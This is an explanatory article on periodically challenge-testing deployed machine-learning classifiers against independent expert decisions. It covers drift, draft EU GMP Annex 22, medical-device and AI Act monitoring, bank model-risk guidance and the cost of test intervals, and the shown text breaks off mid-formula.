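# Periodic challenge testing of deployed classifiers against expert decisions

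## What a challenge test is and why a deployed classifier needs one

A challenge test is a planned test of a machine-learning classifier that is already in use. The organisation running it picks fresh or deliberately unusual cases, asks experts to decide them without seeing the model's answers, and compares the two sets of decisions. Drug manufacturers, hospitals and banks have reason to repeat the test periodically, because a classifier that did well before deployment can fail on inputs unlike its training data, such as records from a new site or images from a new scanner.

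Sachin Bhandari describes a failure of this kind in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026). Bhandari, a consultant, advised a European pharmaceutical company that had built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are recorded departures from procedure that a drug manufacturer has to investigate. The tool used the incident description and the answers to a few follow-up questions to propose a risk class and text for the corrective action. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable by itself. During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared several months of classifications and saw that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. Some should have been rated high. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, so its incident reports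 lacked words such as "sterile" that the higher scores depended on.

Bhandari, a consultant, describes one unnamed client and gives neither the number of deviations nor the share that the model underrated. The account is good evidence that the failure can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often. The client afterwards tightened its change control, the documented procedure a regulated firm uses to assess and approve any change to a validated system. Staff now need a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site outside its training data. That rule would have prevented this error, but it offers less protection at a site that was in the training data and has since taken on new products, because staff may not notice that anything needs approval.

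### What the model learned and where people use it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as low, medium or high risk. Developers train it on past cases that are already labeled, adjusting its internal numbers (the parameters) until its outputs match those labels closely enough. Many classifiers compute a score first and use a threshold to turn it into a decision. Developers can make these classifiers more or less cautious by moving the threshold, without retraining them.

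A locked model's parameters stay fixed during use. PIC/S's *Annex 22* (2025), a draft addition on artificial intelligence to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice, calls such a model "static". If a locked model's results get worse, the inputs, the correct answers, or the equipment and software that prepare the inputs and handle the outputs must have changed.

The training domain is the range of inputs in the model's training data. The input sample space, a term from the draft annex, is the range the model is supposed to handle, including common and rare variations. PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, proposes that firms divide this space into subgroups where that makes sense, by site, equipment, material or type of defect. The two ranges can differ a good deal, since whoever writes the intended use sets the input sample space, while the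 training domain depends on whoever collected the data. Nothing in the computation stops a classifier from labelling an input unlike any of its training cases. One classifier, for example, labelled packaging deviations "low" and "medium" just as it did sterile ones.

The mismatch can be much harder to see than the one between two factories. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, counted differences in acquisition and image processing across mammography systems in the United Kingdom. They were concerned that AI software trained on one set of processed images may do less well on images from other systems or settings. The images can fall outside the training domain even when the women, the disease and the labels are the same.

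### Three kinds of drift

Drift refers to changes after deployment that can make a model's earlier test results unreliable. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group on drift convened by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. The paper compares two blocks of data, $b1$ and $b2$, such as last year's cases and this year's. $X$ stands for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome or correct label.

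| Kind of drift | Expression | Example from Rotalinti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | $P_{b1}(X) \neq P_{b2}(X)$ | A software update to mammography equipment altered the images, and an unchanged AI model recalled about three times as many women |
| Target drift | $P_{b1}(y) \neq P_{b2}(y)$ | COVID-19 changed the rate of pneumonia, on which earlier models had learned pre-pandemic figures |
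| Concept drift | $P_{b1}(y \mid X) \neq P_{b2}(y \mid X)$ | New diagnostic criteria move the threshold for HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure, so the same blood value calls for a different diagnosis |

A short formula connects these expressions to performance. If $f$ is a locked classifier, its accuracy on block $b$ is

$$A_b = \sum_x P_b(X = x)\; P_b(y = f(x) \mid X = x).$$

Since $f$ does not change, accuracy can change only through the two probabilities. Either the mix of inputs changes, which is covariate drift, or the same inputs now have different correct answers, which is concept drift. Target drift, a change in how often each label occurs, cannot happen without at least one of these, because the frequency of each label is a sum over the same two terms, $P_b(y) = \sum_x P_b(X = x)\,P_b(y \mid X = x)$. It is still useful to name target drift separately because people often notice a change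 in the number of cases before they notice its source. Also, when a condition becomes rarer, a larger share of the model's positive results will be false, even if its sensitivity (the share of true cases that it finds) and its specificity (the share of healthy cases that it clears) stay the same.

Real events seldom fit a single category. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which reduced the number of cases and also changed the relation between infection and death. They also warn that a fall in performance does not by itself indicate concept drift, because the other two kinds can produce the same pattern. They list a change to the model's decision threshold as a cause of concept drift, but moving only the threshold changes $f$ and not $P(y \mid X)$, so in a regulated firm it fits better under change control.

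By these definitions, the packaging site is mainly a case of covariate drift. The difference was between sites rather than over time, but the MHRA group counts both as drift. There may also have been concept drift if the same wording implies a different risk in packaging than in sterile filling, which Bhandari's account does not establish.

A new product class can also cause a problem that the three expressions do not show. Suppose that a manufacturer adds a new type of syringe to its packaging line. If the quality team still sorts the resulting deviations into low, medium and high, the model may misclassify them, but it can still output the right label, and developers can try to correct the errors by retraining on examples from the new line. But the syringe may also bring a type of defect for which a defect classifier has no label. For those inputs $f(x)$ can never equal $y$, and neither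 moving the threshold nor adding training data with the old labels will help. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that when a new disease appears, a chest X-ray classifier with two possible answers may label it normal.

PIC/S suggests that firms consider an "undecided" output when the model's confidence is very low. This catches an unfamiliar defect only if the confidence is low, and classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Letting the experts in a challenge test answer "none of these" is a more dependable way to find a missing label. If their form offers only the model's own labels, they will have to put the new defect in an existing category, and the comparison may then count the model's error as agreement.

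### The test as a loop

Drug manufacturers already run challenge tests on the automated machines that inspect vials and syringes for particles and damage. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, an opinion piece on the blog of the engineering society ISPE, Klimas traces the practice to Knapp's method for visual inspection. Inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly to estimate each container's probability of rejection, and the firm uses these probabilities to qualify people and machines. According to the PDA Letter, paragraph 8.32 of Annex 1, the European guideline on sterile products, expects firms to challenge automated inspection equipment with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals throughout the batch. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* notes that the paragraph doesn't specify how often.

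Klimas wants to extend this to AI in manufacturing generally, with a curated "golden set" of hard cases and a cycle of qualification and requalification like the one for human inspectors. His larger aim is to get models accepted even if their output can vary on identical inputs. The draft annex would keep such models out of critical uses. One can adopt the cycle without taking a side on whether to allow them.

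The analogy has a limit. The makers of an inspection kit know which vials are cracked. Nobody knows in advance whether a packaging deviation is high risk, because that is a judgement, and experts have to make it. A kit of known defects is also silent about defects that its makers never thought of. A challenge test of a classifier therefore needs fresh cases and an independent source of correct answers, and one round of it runs through six steps:

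1. A date in the calendar or an event starts the round. For the deviation classifier, the obvious event was the plan to use it at a packaging site.
2. The organisers choose the challenge set, meaning the cases for this round. It would have included packaging deviations, with some that looked serious. Alongside the fresh cases they can rerun an anchor set, a fixed and protected set that stays the same in every round.
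3. Experts decide each case independently of the model. Their settled answer is the reference decision.
4. The organisers compare the model's outputs with the reference decisions, subgroup by subgroup, and check the results against acceptance criteria, the performance limits that they fixed beforehand.
5. If the model falls short, they look for the reason. The MHRA group proposes to establish first whether performance has deteriorated, then to examine the population and the quality of measurement, and finally to review labelling practice and definitions.
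6. The firm acts. It may keep the model as it is, restrict its use, retrain it, or carry out a rollback, a return to an earlier approved version of the model or its surrounding system. Any of these changes goes through change control, and the changed system then becomes the subject of the next round.

If a locked model gives identical outputs for identical inputs, its results on the anchor set should not change between rounds. If they do, the organisers can set aside drift in the world and look for an altered setting, a different software version or a fault in how the system prepares its inputs. Unchanged results do not show that the classifier is rating new cases correctly. An anchor set of sterile-site deviations would have produced perfect, unchanging scores throughout the months in which the classifier was underrating the packaging site.

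### Other checks and what they miss

Firms have three other ways to check a classifier, and a challenge test replaces none of them.

The acceptance test comes before deployment. Under the draft annex, a firm would test the model on data not used in its development, cover all subgroups, and require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Such a test would have exposed the packaging error if the intended use and the test data had included packaging. But an acceptance test cannot include products that do not exist yet or scanner updates that the manufacturer has not released.

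Even a large test on past cases can miss problems that appear in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers two evaluations of Google's mammography system in the British National Health Service. The first used 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. Few manufacturers will ever assemble an acceptance test that large. The system had a sensitivity of 0.541, against 0.437 for the first human reader, and a specificity of 0.943 against 0.952, which was within the researchers' preset margin. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without letting it affect care, and found that the distribution of the data had shifted and the threshold needed recalibration.

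Monitoring inputs without labels is a continuous check. Software compares incoming data, and often the model's scores, with a reference sample and raises an alarm when they differ. This takes little effort because no expert has to decide anything. In terms of the formula above, it can detect changes in $P(X)$ and in the distribution of $f(X)$, but it has no access to $y$.

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) applied four monitors that do not use labels to 1.37 million Lending Club loans and introduced several kinds of artificial drift. When he changed only the relation between the applicants' features and the outcomes, every monitor's reading changed by exactly zero in every time window. This was inevitable, because a quantity that does not depend on the labels stays the same when only the labels change, and Solozobov presents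 the zero as a check on a structural limit. The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also concludes from theory that changes in the inputs can be detected without labels, but that detecting concept drift requires labels and that the loss of performance cannot be estimated accurately without further assumptions.

Monitors can also raise an alarm when a classifier's predictions have not meaningfully changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two locked chest X-ray classifiers in directions that do not affect their outputs. All 18 output values stayed the same to within about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, yet a monitor of the internal representation raised an alarm in all six trials. This finding follows from linear algebra and would hold for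 an excellent classifier too. The results provide little evidence about clinical performance, because both classifiers were weak on the external images and had missed the quality threshold that the researchers set.

There is still a good case for monitors. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital system before and after COVID-19 emerged. The classifier's average AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks diseased above healthy cases, hardly changed when the first wave arrived. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the shift in the data, though with a delay. The flat average is partly good news, since drift that does not harm performance cannot lower the score. But averages can also hide harm. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases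 moved more. A challenge test that reports only an average would have the same weakness.

With samples of 500 images, the monitor detected none of the artificial increases in the share of male patients, but with 4,000 it detected an increase of 40%. A small clinic may need months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays, so input monitoring works better as a trigger for a challenge test than as a substitute for one.

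Banks are the main example of organisations that eventually receive correct labels without asking an expert. By Solozobov's figures, those labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive for card payments and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. An expert panel can deliver its decisions sooner, but for a loan it can only judge whether the application was sound on the available information, not whether the borrower will repay. The organisers should therefore keep panel decisions separate from repayment outcomes.

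The pharmaceutical company relied on the remaining check, human review of each output, in which someone looks at every case before anything happens. The draft annex lets a firm test a model less if it documents the reviewer's responsibility and monitors the reviewer's consistency. But the company's reviewers saw the model's proposal before forming their own view, and people in that position tend to follow the model. They also looked at one deviation at a time, and a rating of "medium" for a single packaging event seldom looks absurd on its own.

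A hypothetical example illustrates the second disadvantage. Suppose that one packaging deviation in 20 deserves a high rating, and that the model never gives one but rates all the others correctly. A reviewer who handles 20 deviations a month will see 19 correct ratings and one that is a step too low. The model agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all the events that matter most. Now suppose that the organisers of a challenge test pick 20 packaging deviations that look serious, and that the experts, working without the model's ratings, rate ten of them high. The model will score zero out of ten on that class, so the organisers can detect the problem without several months of records.

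Reviewers still catch mistakes that a challenge test cannot, because a test covers a limited number of cases a few times a year. If the classifier makes an isolated and obvious mistake between two rounds, the person who approves that output is the one who can stop it.

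## What the rules require in medicines, medical devices and banking

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and banks expect organisations to keep checking a model after deployment, but they rarely prescribe how. Annex 1 is an exception, because it requires regular challenges of automated inspection machines. An organisation that uses a classifier to rate deviations, read mammograms or score loan applications has to work out for itself whether its duty to monitor includes testing the classifier on new cases against independent expert decisions.

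The most detailed text on the question is draft Annex 22, which the European Commission and PIC/S put out for consultation in 2025. It applies to locked models that always give the same output for the same input, in uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It probably covers a tool that rates deviations, since too low a rating can leave a serious problem without proper corrective action.

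### How draft Annex 22 sets up the acceptance test

Under clause 3.1, a firm would describe the model's intended use before acceptance testing starts, including the input sample space, any limitations, and inputs that could be erroneous or biased. A process subject matter expert, someone who knows the manufacturing step, would be responsible for making sure the description is adequate.

This description later determines what kind of failure has occurred, although the risk to patients is the same either way. If the description of the deviation classifier had included packaging, the low ratings there would have been a failure of the model and of the test that passed it. If it had covered only sterile manufacturing, the firm would have been using the model outside its intended use, and whoever extended it to the new site would be at fault.

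In clause 3.2, PIC/S suggests dividing cases into subgroups by site, equipment and material, and also by the severity of a defect and the decision itself, such as "accept" or "reject". Dividing cases by decision would expose a model that agrees with the experts on most deviations but misses the serious ones.

Under clause 4.3, the acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. As Bhandari points out in Pharmaceutical Online, the firm therefore needs a measurement of how well people do the job today.

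The floor is hard to apply when a model does better than people on one metric and worse on another. Google's mammography system, for example, had higher sensitivity than the first human reader but slightly lower specificity, which the researchers accepted because it was within their preset margin. Mammography is outside the draft's scope, but a vial inspection model could easily show the same trade-off. Clause 4.3 contains no margin, so on a literal reading the model would fail on specificity however many more cracked vials it found.

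The baseline also goes out of date. Once a model has taken over, nobody carries out the old process, and a figure from before deployment is a poor guide to how people would handle a product launched last month. Experts can supply a new baseline by deciding fresh cases without the model, although a panel working carefully on a test will probably do better than a busy quality team in routine work.

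Clause 5 describes test data that would suit a challenge set. The cases should represent the full input sample space, including its rare variations, and every subgroup should be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", which PIC/S does not quantify. The firm documents why it selected the cases and justifies any that it leaves out. The labels should have a very high degree of correctness, and PIC/S suggests independent verification by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. It advises against using generative AI to produce test cases or labels.

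Clause 6 covers the independence of test data, which PIC/S takes to mean that nobody has used the data to develop, train or tune the model. Fresh cases meet this condition easily because they arose after training ended. For an anchor set, the firm would have to restrict access, log every access and change, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how many times it has used the data for testing. Staff who have had access to the test data should not help train the same model. If the firm is too small for that, they may help only alongside a colleague who hasn't had access. Cases that the model got wrong in a challenge test can no longer serve as independent test data if developers retrain the model on them.

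PIC/S does not mention whether experts may see the model's answers when labelling test cases. The cases can be entirely new to the model even if the experts saw its answers. A firm could comply with clause 6 using such labels, but it would struggle to defend them as highly correct under clause 5.

### What the draft asks for during operation

Clause 10.1 contains the draft's clearest trigger for a new test. The firm puts the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. After any change to them, the firm evaluates whether to retest, and it has to justify fully any decision not to. This includes changes to the physical objects that the model uses as input, such as a new type of syringe on the packaging line. But the clause only works if somebody notices the change, so the firm could miss a gradual darkening of a supplier's glass if nobody reports it.

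Under clause 10.3, firms should regularly monitor the model's performance, "as defined by its metrics". There is a good argument that this already implies fresh labels. One of the metrics that PIC/S lists for classifiers is sensitivity, which depends on how many true cases the model missed. The model's outputs alone don't show this number, so someone has to establish the correct answer for cases the model let through.

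The argument is not conclusive, because the clause gives the monitoring the narrower purpose of detecting changes in the computerised system, such as deterioration or different lighting. A firm can do that without new expert decisions by rerunning old cases whose labels it already has. To detect a change in lighting, it would need to put the same physical vials back under the camera, because stored images predate the change. A firm could also take its labels from routine work, but the results can be badly misleading. If Bhandari's client had counted its quality team's approvals as correct labels, the tool would have had a perfect score.

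Clause 10.4 covers only the inputs. It would require firms to check regularly whether incoming data are still within the sample space and the intended use, and to define metrics for drift in those data. At the packaging site, a monitor that compared vocabulary would probably have raised an alarm, but someone would still have had to find out whether the ratings were wrong.

Clause 10.5 applies when a person makes the final decision and the firm has tested the model less for that reason. It calls for records of the human review and, depending on how critical the process is, may require the firm to review or test every output, as Bhandari's client already did. Clause 3.3 adds a more useful duty to monitor the reviewer's consistency "like any other manual process". Human visual inspectors requalify on prepared samples, so PIC/S comes closer to requiring a recurring test of the reviewer than of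 the model.

A challenge test with fresh cases and expert labels is therefore one way to comply with clause 10.3, and a strong response to a change under 10.1. But PIC/S doesn't name this test or expressly ask for new expert decisions once the model is in use. It doesn't set an interval either, and "regularly" is the only indication of frequency in 10.3 and 10.4. Since clause 2.3 ties all the activities to risk, a firm would have to choose its own interval and explain to an inspector why it suits the harm a wrong output could do.

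### The status of the draft and the rules in force

The annex was still a consultation draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November 2026. The consultation had closed on 7 October 2025 with about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency told industry representatives that it was revising the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026).

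The annex's wording may still change. Industry associations at that meeting wanted a more flexible approach that could allow generative models in critical uses. The specialist publisher GMP-Verlag reported that EMA was reassessing the exclusion of these models, with an expert workshop planned for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The associations also requested templates, checklists and worked examples, but the regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context. Although the regulators were discussing AI guidance in general, their reply makes a fixed test interval in the final annex look unlikely.

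If adopted, Annex 22 would join EudraLex Volume 4, which is guidance, while the binding duties come from EU legislation, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor. Binding rules can later replace such guidance. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that makers of veterinary medicines have had to follow directly applicable manufacturing regulations since 16 July 2026, with "shall" in place of the "should" of the earlier guidance.

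Until Annex 22 takes effect, firms have to apply Annex 11, the existing annex on computerised systems, according to Scilife, another vendor. Annex 11 already calls for periodic evaluation of such systems, including their performance. A periodic review exposed the packaging error, and a firm can add a challenge test to its next review without waiting for Annex 22.

The United States has no rule specific to AI in drug manufacturing. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) treats the general manufacturing regulations, 21 CFR parts 210 and 211, as flexible enough to cover it. Even without a specific rule, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken enforcement action. Scilife reports that an FDA warning letter in April 2026 included a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI in manufacturing.

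EMA and the FDA also issued ten joint principles for AI in January 2026, covering a medicine's life from early research through manufacturing to safety monitoring. The principles provide for regular monitoring and periodic re-evaluation of models as data and conditions of use change, according to *Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств* in the Russian trade outlet PharmaPractice. This is closer to a periodic test than anything in clause 10 of the draft annex. But the principles are a general framework, not binding law (Infor.pl, *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*).

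### Who has to test, and against what

Drug manufacturers and banks are responsible for the models they use, including those they buy. For medical devices, the manufacturer, not the hospital, has the main responsibility.

| Rules | Binding? | Who tests | Reference | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | No; guidance once adopted | The drug manufacturer using the model | Verified labels at acceptance; open during operation | "Regularly", and possibly after a change |
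| Medical device law, with US and UK guidance on machine learning | The law is; the guidance is not | The device manufacturer | Performance as intended; no single method | Depends on the device and its setting |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider of the system | Performance data from actual use | Ongoing |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | No | The bank | Real-world outcomes | Depends on the model and its importance |
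| EU drug safety | AI guidance still to come | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### Medical devices and the AI Act

The manufacturer of an AI medical device has to show that the device performs as intended throughout its life. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that regulators usually require manufacturers to monitor devices continuously, rather than doing so themselves, and enforce this duty through audits and post-market surveillance (collecting evidence on a product after its sale). In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA agreed on ten guiding principles for machine learning that include monitoring deployed models. The FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out model changes in advance. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) describes a UK approach that relies on guidance, codes of practice and regulatory sandboxes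 such as the MHRA's AI Airlock.

Neither the MHRA's expert group nor the principles it discusses set how often to monitor. Rotalinti and colleagues expect few updates for a model trained on large, stable datasets or used in a population that changes little. A model trained on limited data or used in a fast-changing clinic may need more frequent checks. This is sensible, but a manufacturer that sells to a hundred hospitals will supply both stable and fast-changing ones.

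The division of labour also has a practical weakness, because the manufacturer of an AI model may not know which hospitals have updated their scanners, and an update can triple the number of women recalled. The hospital knows or can find out, and it has the new images and radiologists who can read them. It can fill this gap by running its own challenge test, even if device law puts the main duty on the manufacturer.

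Hospitals in the United Kingdom have a further reason to check deployed models for drift. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, updated its guidance on AI in March 2023. According to Rotalinti and colleagues' summary, organisations should maintain a model's statistical accuracy after deployment, because drift can lead to unfair processing of personal data. The guidance applies to every use of AI that processes personal data, and drift that makes results worse for one group of patients could raise a legal problem even if the clinical risk is small.

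The EU's AI Act adds a monitoring duty for systems it classes as high-risk, which will probably include AI medical devices. As the lawyer Gauci (2026) describes it in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, providers must set up a monitoring system, collect and analyse performance data after deployment, and use the findings in their risk management. Gauci does not describe any obligation to commission independent expert decisions. A provider could instead collect complaints, user corrections and later diagnoses, which all depend on someone having noticed a problem or followed up a patient.

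The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and the duty will now apply later than lawmakers first planned. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) lists the new dates from the political agreement in May: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products under sectoral safety law, including medical devices. The agreement also included a mechanism to limit the Act's requirements where the EU's medical device regulations already cover similar ground. Some device manufacturers may therefore do much of their monitoring under device law even after 2028. The device regulations already apply, so the delay gives manufacturers no reason to stop checking a model before then.

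### Bank models

American banks worked under the guidance SR 11-7 for 15 years. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers statistical models and machine learning but not generative AI, and the supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

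The guidance keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts at every stage of a model's life. This is much broader than challenge testing. For example, an expert who disputes an assumption in a meeting and gets the developers to change it has provided effective challenge without running any cases through the model. The supervisors set three conditions for the people who do this: relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. The last condition would be worth adopting in a challenge test, because an expert panel's finding that a model underrates every serious deviation at a site is of little use if the panel reports to a manager who can ignore it.

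"Outcomes analysis" is closer to challenge testing. The bank compares the model's outputs with actual results, for example by checking predicted defaults against actual defaults. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model.

In a challenge test, the experts' decisions are the reference for the model. But under SR 26-2, when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the bank can use outcomes to check that judgement too. This is better where outcomes exist, because a panel of loan officers can agree unanimously and still be wrong about who will repay.

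But a bank that has just launched a new loan product has to wait a year or more for outcomes, and it only sees them for the applicants it accepted. If the model wrongly rejects a new type of applicant, there is no repayment record to expose the mistake. Independent credit experts can review the rejected applications straight away. Their decisions are weaker evidence than repayment, but the bank may have nothing better for those applicants.

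SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval for validation and monitoring. Their frequency depends on the model, the available data, and the model's materiality, which combines how much business depends on it with what the bank uses it for. SR 11-7 had recommended reviewing each model at least once a year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had already clarified in an earlier bulletin that community banks did not have to validate their models annually, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also announced that supervisors would soon request information on banks' use of AI, so further changes are possible.

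The guidance is firmer on bought models. Banks should validate them and compare their outputs with outcomes, even if the vendor never shares its code or training data. A challenge test suits these models well because it needs only the inputs and outputs.

### Drug safety

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, largely after approval. Companies and regulators receive reports of suspected side effects and search the medical literature for more. EMA lists screening articles for individual cases and sorting serious reports among the emerging uses of AI in European regulators' own work. A regulator may therefore need to test its own classifier.

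The main international text is the report on AI in pharmacovigilance by Working Group XIV of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS is a non-governmental organisation, so its report is not binding. EMA calls the report an important foundation for future regulatory guidance and is preparing its own guidance, in question-and-answer form, with its safety committee. Until EMA publishes that guidance, a company has to specify in its own procedures who tests a classifier, what they test it against, and how often.

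For some of these tasks the reference is fairly easy to obtain. A second safety specialist can tell whether a report describes a hospital admission by reading it carefully, without seeing the model's answer. It is often uncertain whether the drug caused the admission, however, and later events may never settle it. A company that uses one classifier for both questions should score them separately, because disagreement about the cause may reflect honest doubt among the experts.

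A literature classifier's most serious mistake is to mark an article that reports a side effect as irrelevant. If nobody reads the article, the mistake will not appear in any record of corrections. The company can estimate how often this happens only by having specialists read a sample of the rejected articles.

### Missing methods and a proposed audit cycle

Regulators who leave the method open are partly relying on organisations to know a good one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined this in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and a literature review. According to the abstract, practitioners repeatedly called for guidance on monitoring methods.

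Gauci says the main gap is a lack of validated methods, agreed metrics and standard processes for monitoring AI in production. Organisations often don't have enough reliable correct answers to check a model's outputs against at scale. They also lack a standard way to detect drift in non-deterministic systems and a common definition of an AI incident. Model providers, application developers and deployers each hold information that the others lack, as in the example of the hospital that knows about the scanner update. The consultancy iason also cites costs, a shortage of expertise, privacy constraints and logs scattered across several systems.

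These findings cover AI in general, and some matter less for a locked classifier with three possible labels, because it gives the same output for identical inputs and established metrics such as sensitivity and specificity suit it well. The shortage of correct answers is still a problem. A challenge test works around this by asking experts to decide perhaps a few hundred cases instead of everything the model processes. The small sample makes the results uncertain, and the test misses whatever the organisation's choice of cases left out.

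The European standards body ETSI has proposed a process for the recurring part of the work. Its specification TS 104 008 describes "continuous auditing based conformity assessment", and ETSI presents it as support for organisations preparing for the AI Act. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* sets out the steps:

1. The organisation gathers the requirements that apply to the system from laws, standards, contracts and internal policies.
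2. It translates them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check.
3. A date in the schedule, or an event such as a model update, data drift or a performance anomaly, starts an assessment cycle.
4. Software collects evidence, including logs, test results, model parameters and samples of data, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.
5. If the team corrects a problem, the next cycle measures whether the correction worked.

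The provider can assess the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the evidence, which certification bodies can also use. Each system has named owners responsible for decisions about its risks.

Scheduled and event-based triggers together suit a challenge test, and they would close a gap in clause 10.1 of the draft annex because drift can start a cycle even when nobody has filed a change. Experts still have to supply the correct answers, however. Software can calculate sensitivity every night from the latest labels, but if experts last reviewed cases in March, the October figure still covers only the March cases. A firm that adopts the ETSI cycle would need to date its reference decisions and limit their age, so that expired labels start a new round just as a model update does.

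## Choosing when to test and which cases to use

An organisation can run test rounds on fixed dates or after a known change. Rounds after a known change are usually more efficient because the organisers know where to look. When a manufacturer opens a packaging line, for example, they know which cases to collect and roughly when any errors would have begun, so they can focus the experts' time on the new line. They still need rounds on fixed dates for changes that nobody reports, such as staff at one site gradually writing shorter incident descriptions.

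Different events call for different cases:

| Event | Cases to test first |
|---|---|
| New product class | Cases from the new class, including any that fit none of the model's labels |
| New site | Ordinary and serious cases from that site |
| New or updated equipment | Familiar kinds of case recorded on the new equipment, with the same physical objects where possible |
| New supplier | Units made with the new material, both sound and defective |
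| New coding rule or diagnostic criterion | Old cases near the changed boundary, which experts decide again |
| New model version | The anchor set, then fresh cases |

After a rule change, the organisers can start testing immediately with old cases. A new site will usually have records from before it began using the model. A new product has no past cases, so the organisers have to wait for its first 20 or 30. Until then, people should rate every case without seeing the model's answer.

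Makers of injectable medicines have debated how far events can replace fixed intervals as triggers for testing. Annex 1 asks them to challenge inspection machines at regular intervals throughout a batch. Burazer, Artau and colleagues, in *A View on the Revised Annex 1 Requirements on Visual Inspection Processes*, argue that firms should challenge the machine at the start of each batch and again after events such as a breakdown or unplanned maintenance, but not every hour. For a mid-batch challenge, operators have to stop the machine, clear the product, run a set of defective units, account for every unit in the set and clear the line again. Each time, a cracked test vial could end up among the vials for sale. The four writers work for drug companies that would bear the cost of the stops, but the risk of a mix-up is real.

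Their argument also relies on the machine's own sensors, which raise an alarm if a light dims or a camera moves. A classifier has no sensor to detect whether a given incident report still implies the same risk. An organisation that tested its classifier only after known events would therefore take a bigger chance than a firm that did the same with its cameras.

### What a long interval costs

Suppose that rounds are $T$ months apart and that drift begins at a random moment between two of them. On average, it will be $T/2$ months until the next round. If the experts then need $L$ months to decide the cases, the organisation learns of the problem after an average of

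$$\frac{T}{2} + L$$

months. With annual rounds and two months of labelling, the average delay is eight months. Quarterly rounds reduce it to three and a half, and monthly rounds to two and a half. Beyond a certain point, it helps more to speed up the experts than to test more often.

The harm from a delay in detection can be estimated by multiplying the delay in months by the number of additional errors per month. If a packaging site has one serious deviation a month and the model underrates all of them, it will underrate about eight on average before anyone knows with annual rounds, and three or four with quarterly rounds.

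This assumes that the first round after the drift begins will detect it. If each round detects it only with probability $\pi$, independently of the others, the organisation needs $1/\pi$ rounds on average and the delay becomes

$$T\left(\frac{1}{\pi} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + L.$$

With annual rounds and a probability of one half of finding the problem in each round, the average delay is 20 months. With quarterly rounds and the same weak test, it is six and a half months. But if the challenge set contains no packaging cases, $\pi$ is zero for this problem, and even weekly testing would not find it.

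A failed round also casts doubt on earlier outputs. The drift may have started at any point since the last round that the model passed, so a careful firm would recheck everything since then. In its edition of Annex 1, PIC/S similarly asks firms investigating an adverse trend in visual inspection to assess the impact on product already on the market. After a failed annual test, the recheck could cover more than a year of deviations.

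Risk, volume and the expected speed of change all affect the interval, and a simple model shows how they combine. Let a round cost $C$, let drift begin $\lambda$ times a month on average, and let undetected drift do harm worth $h$ a month. If drift is rare and each round detects it, the average monthly cost is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \lambda h\left(\frac{T}{2} + L\right),$$

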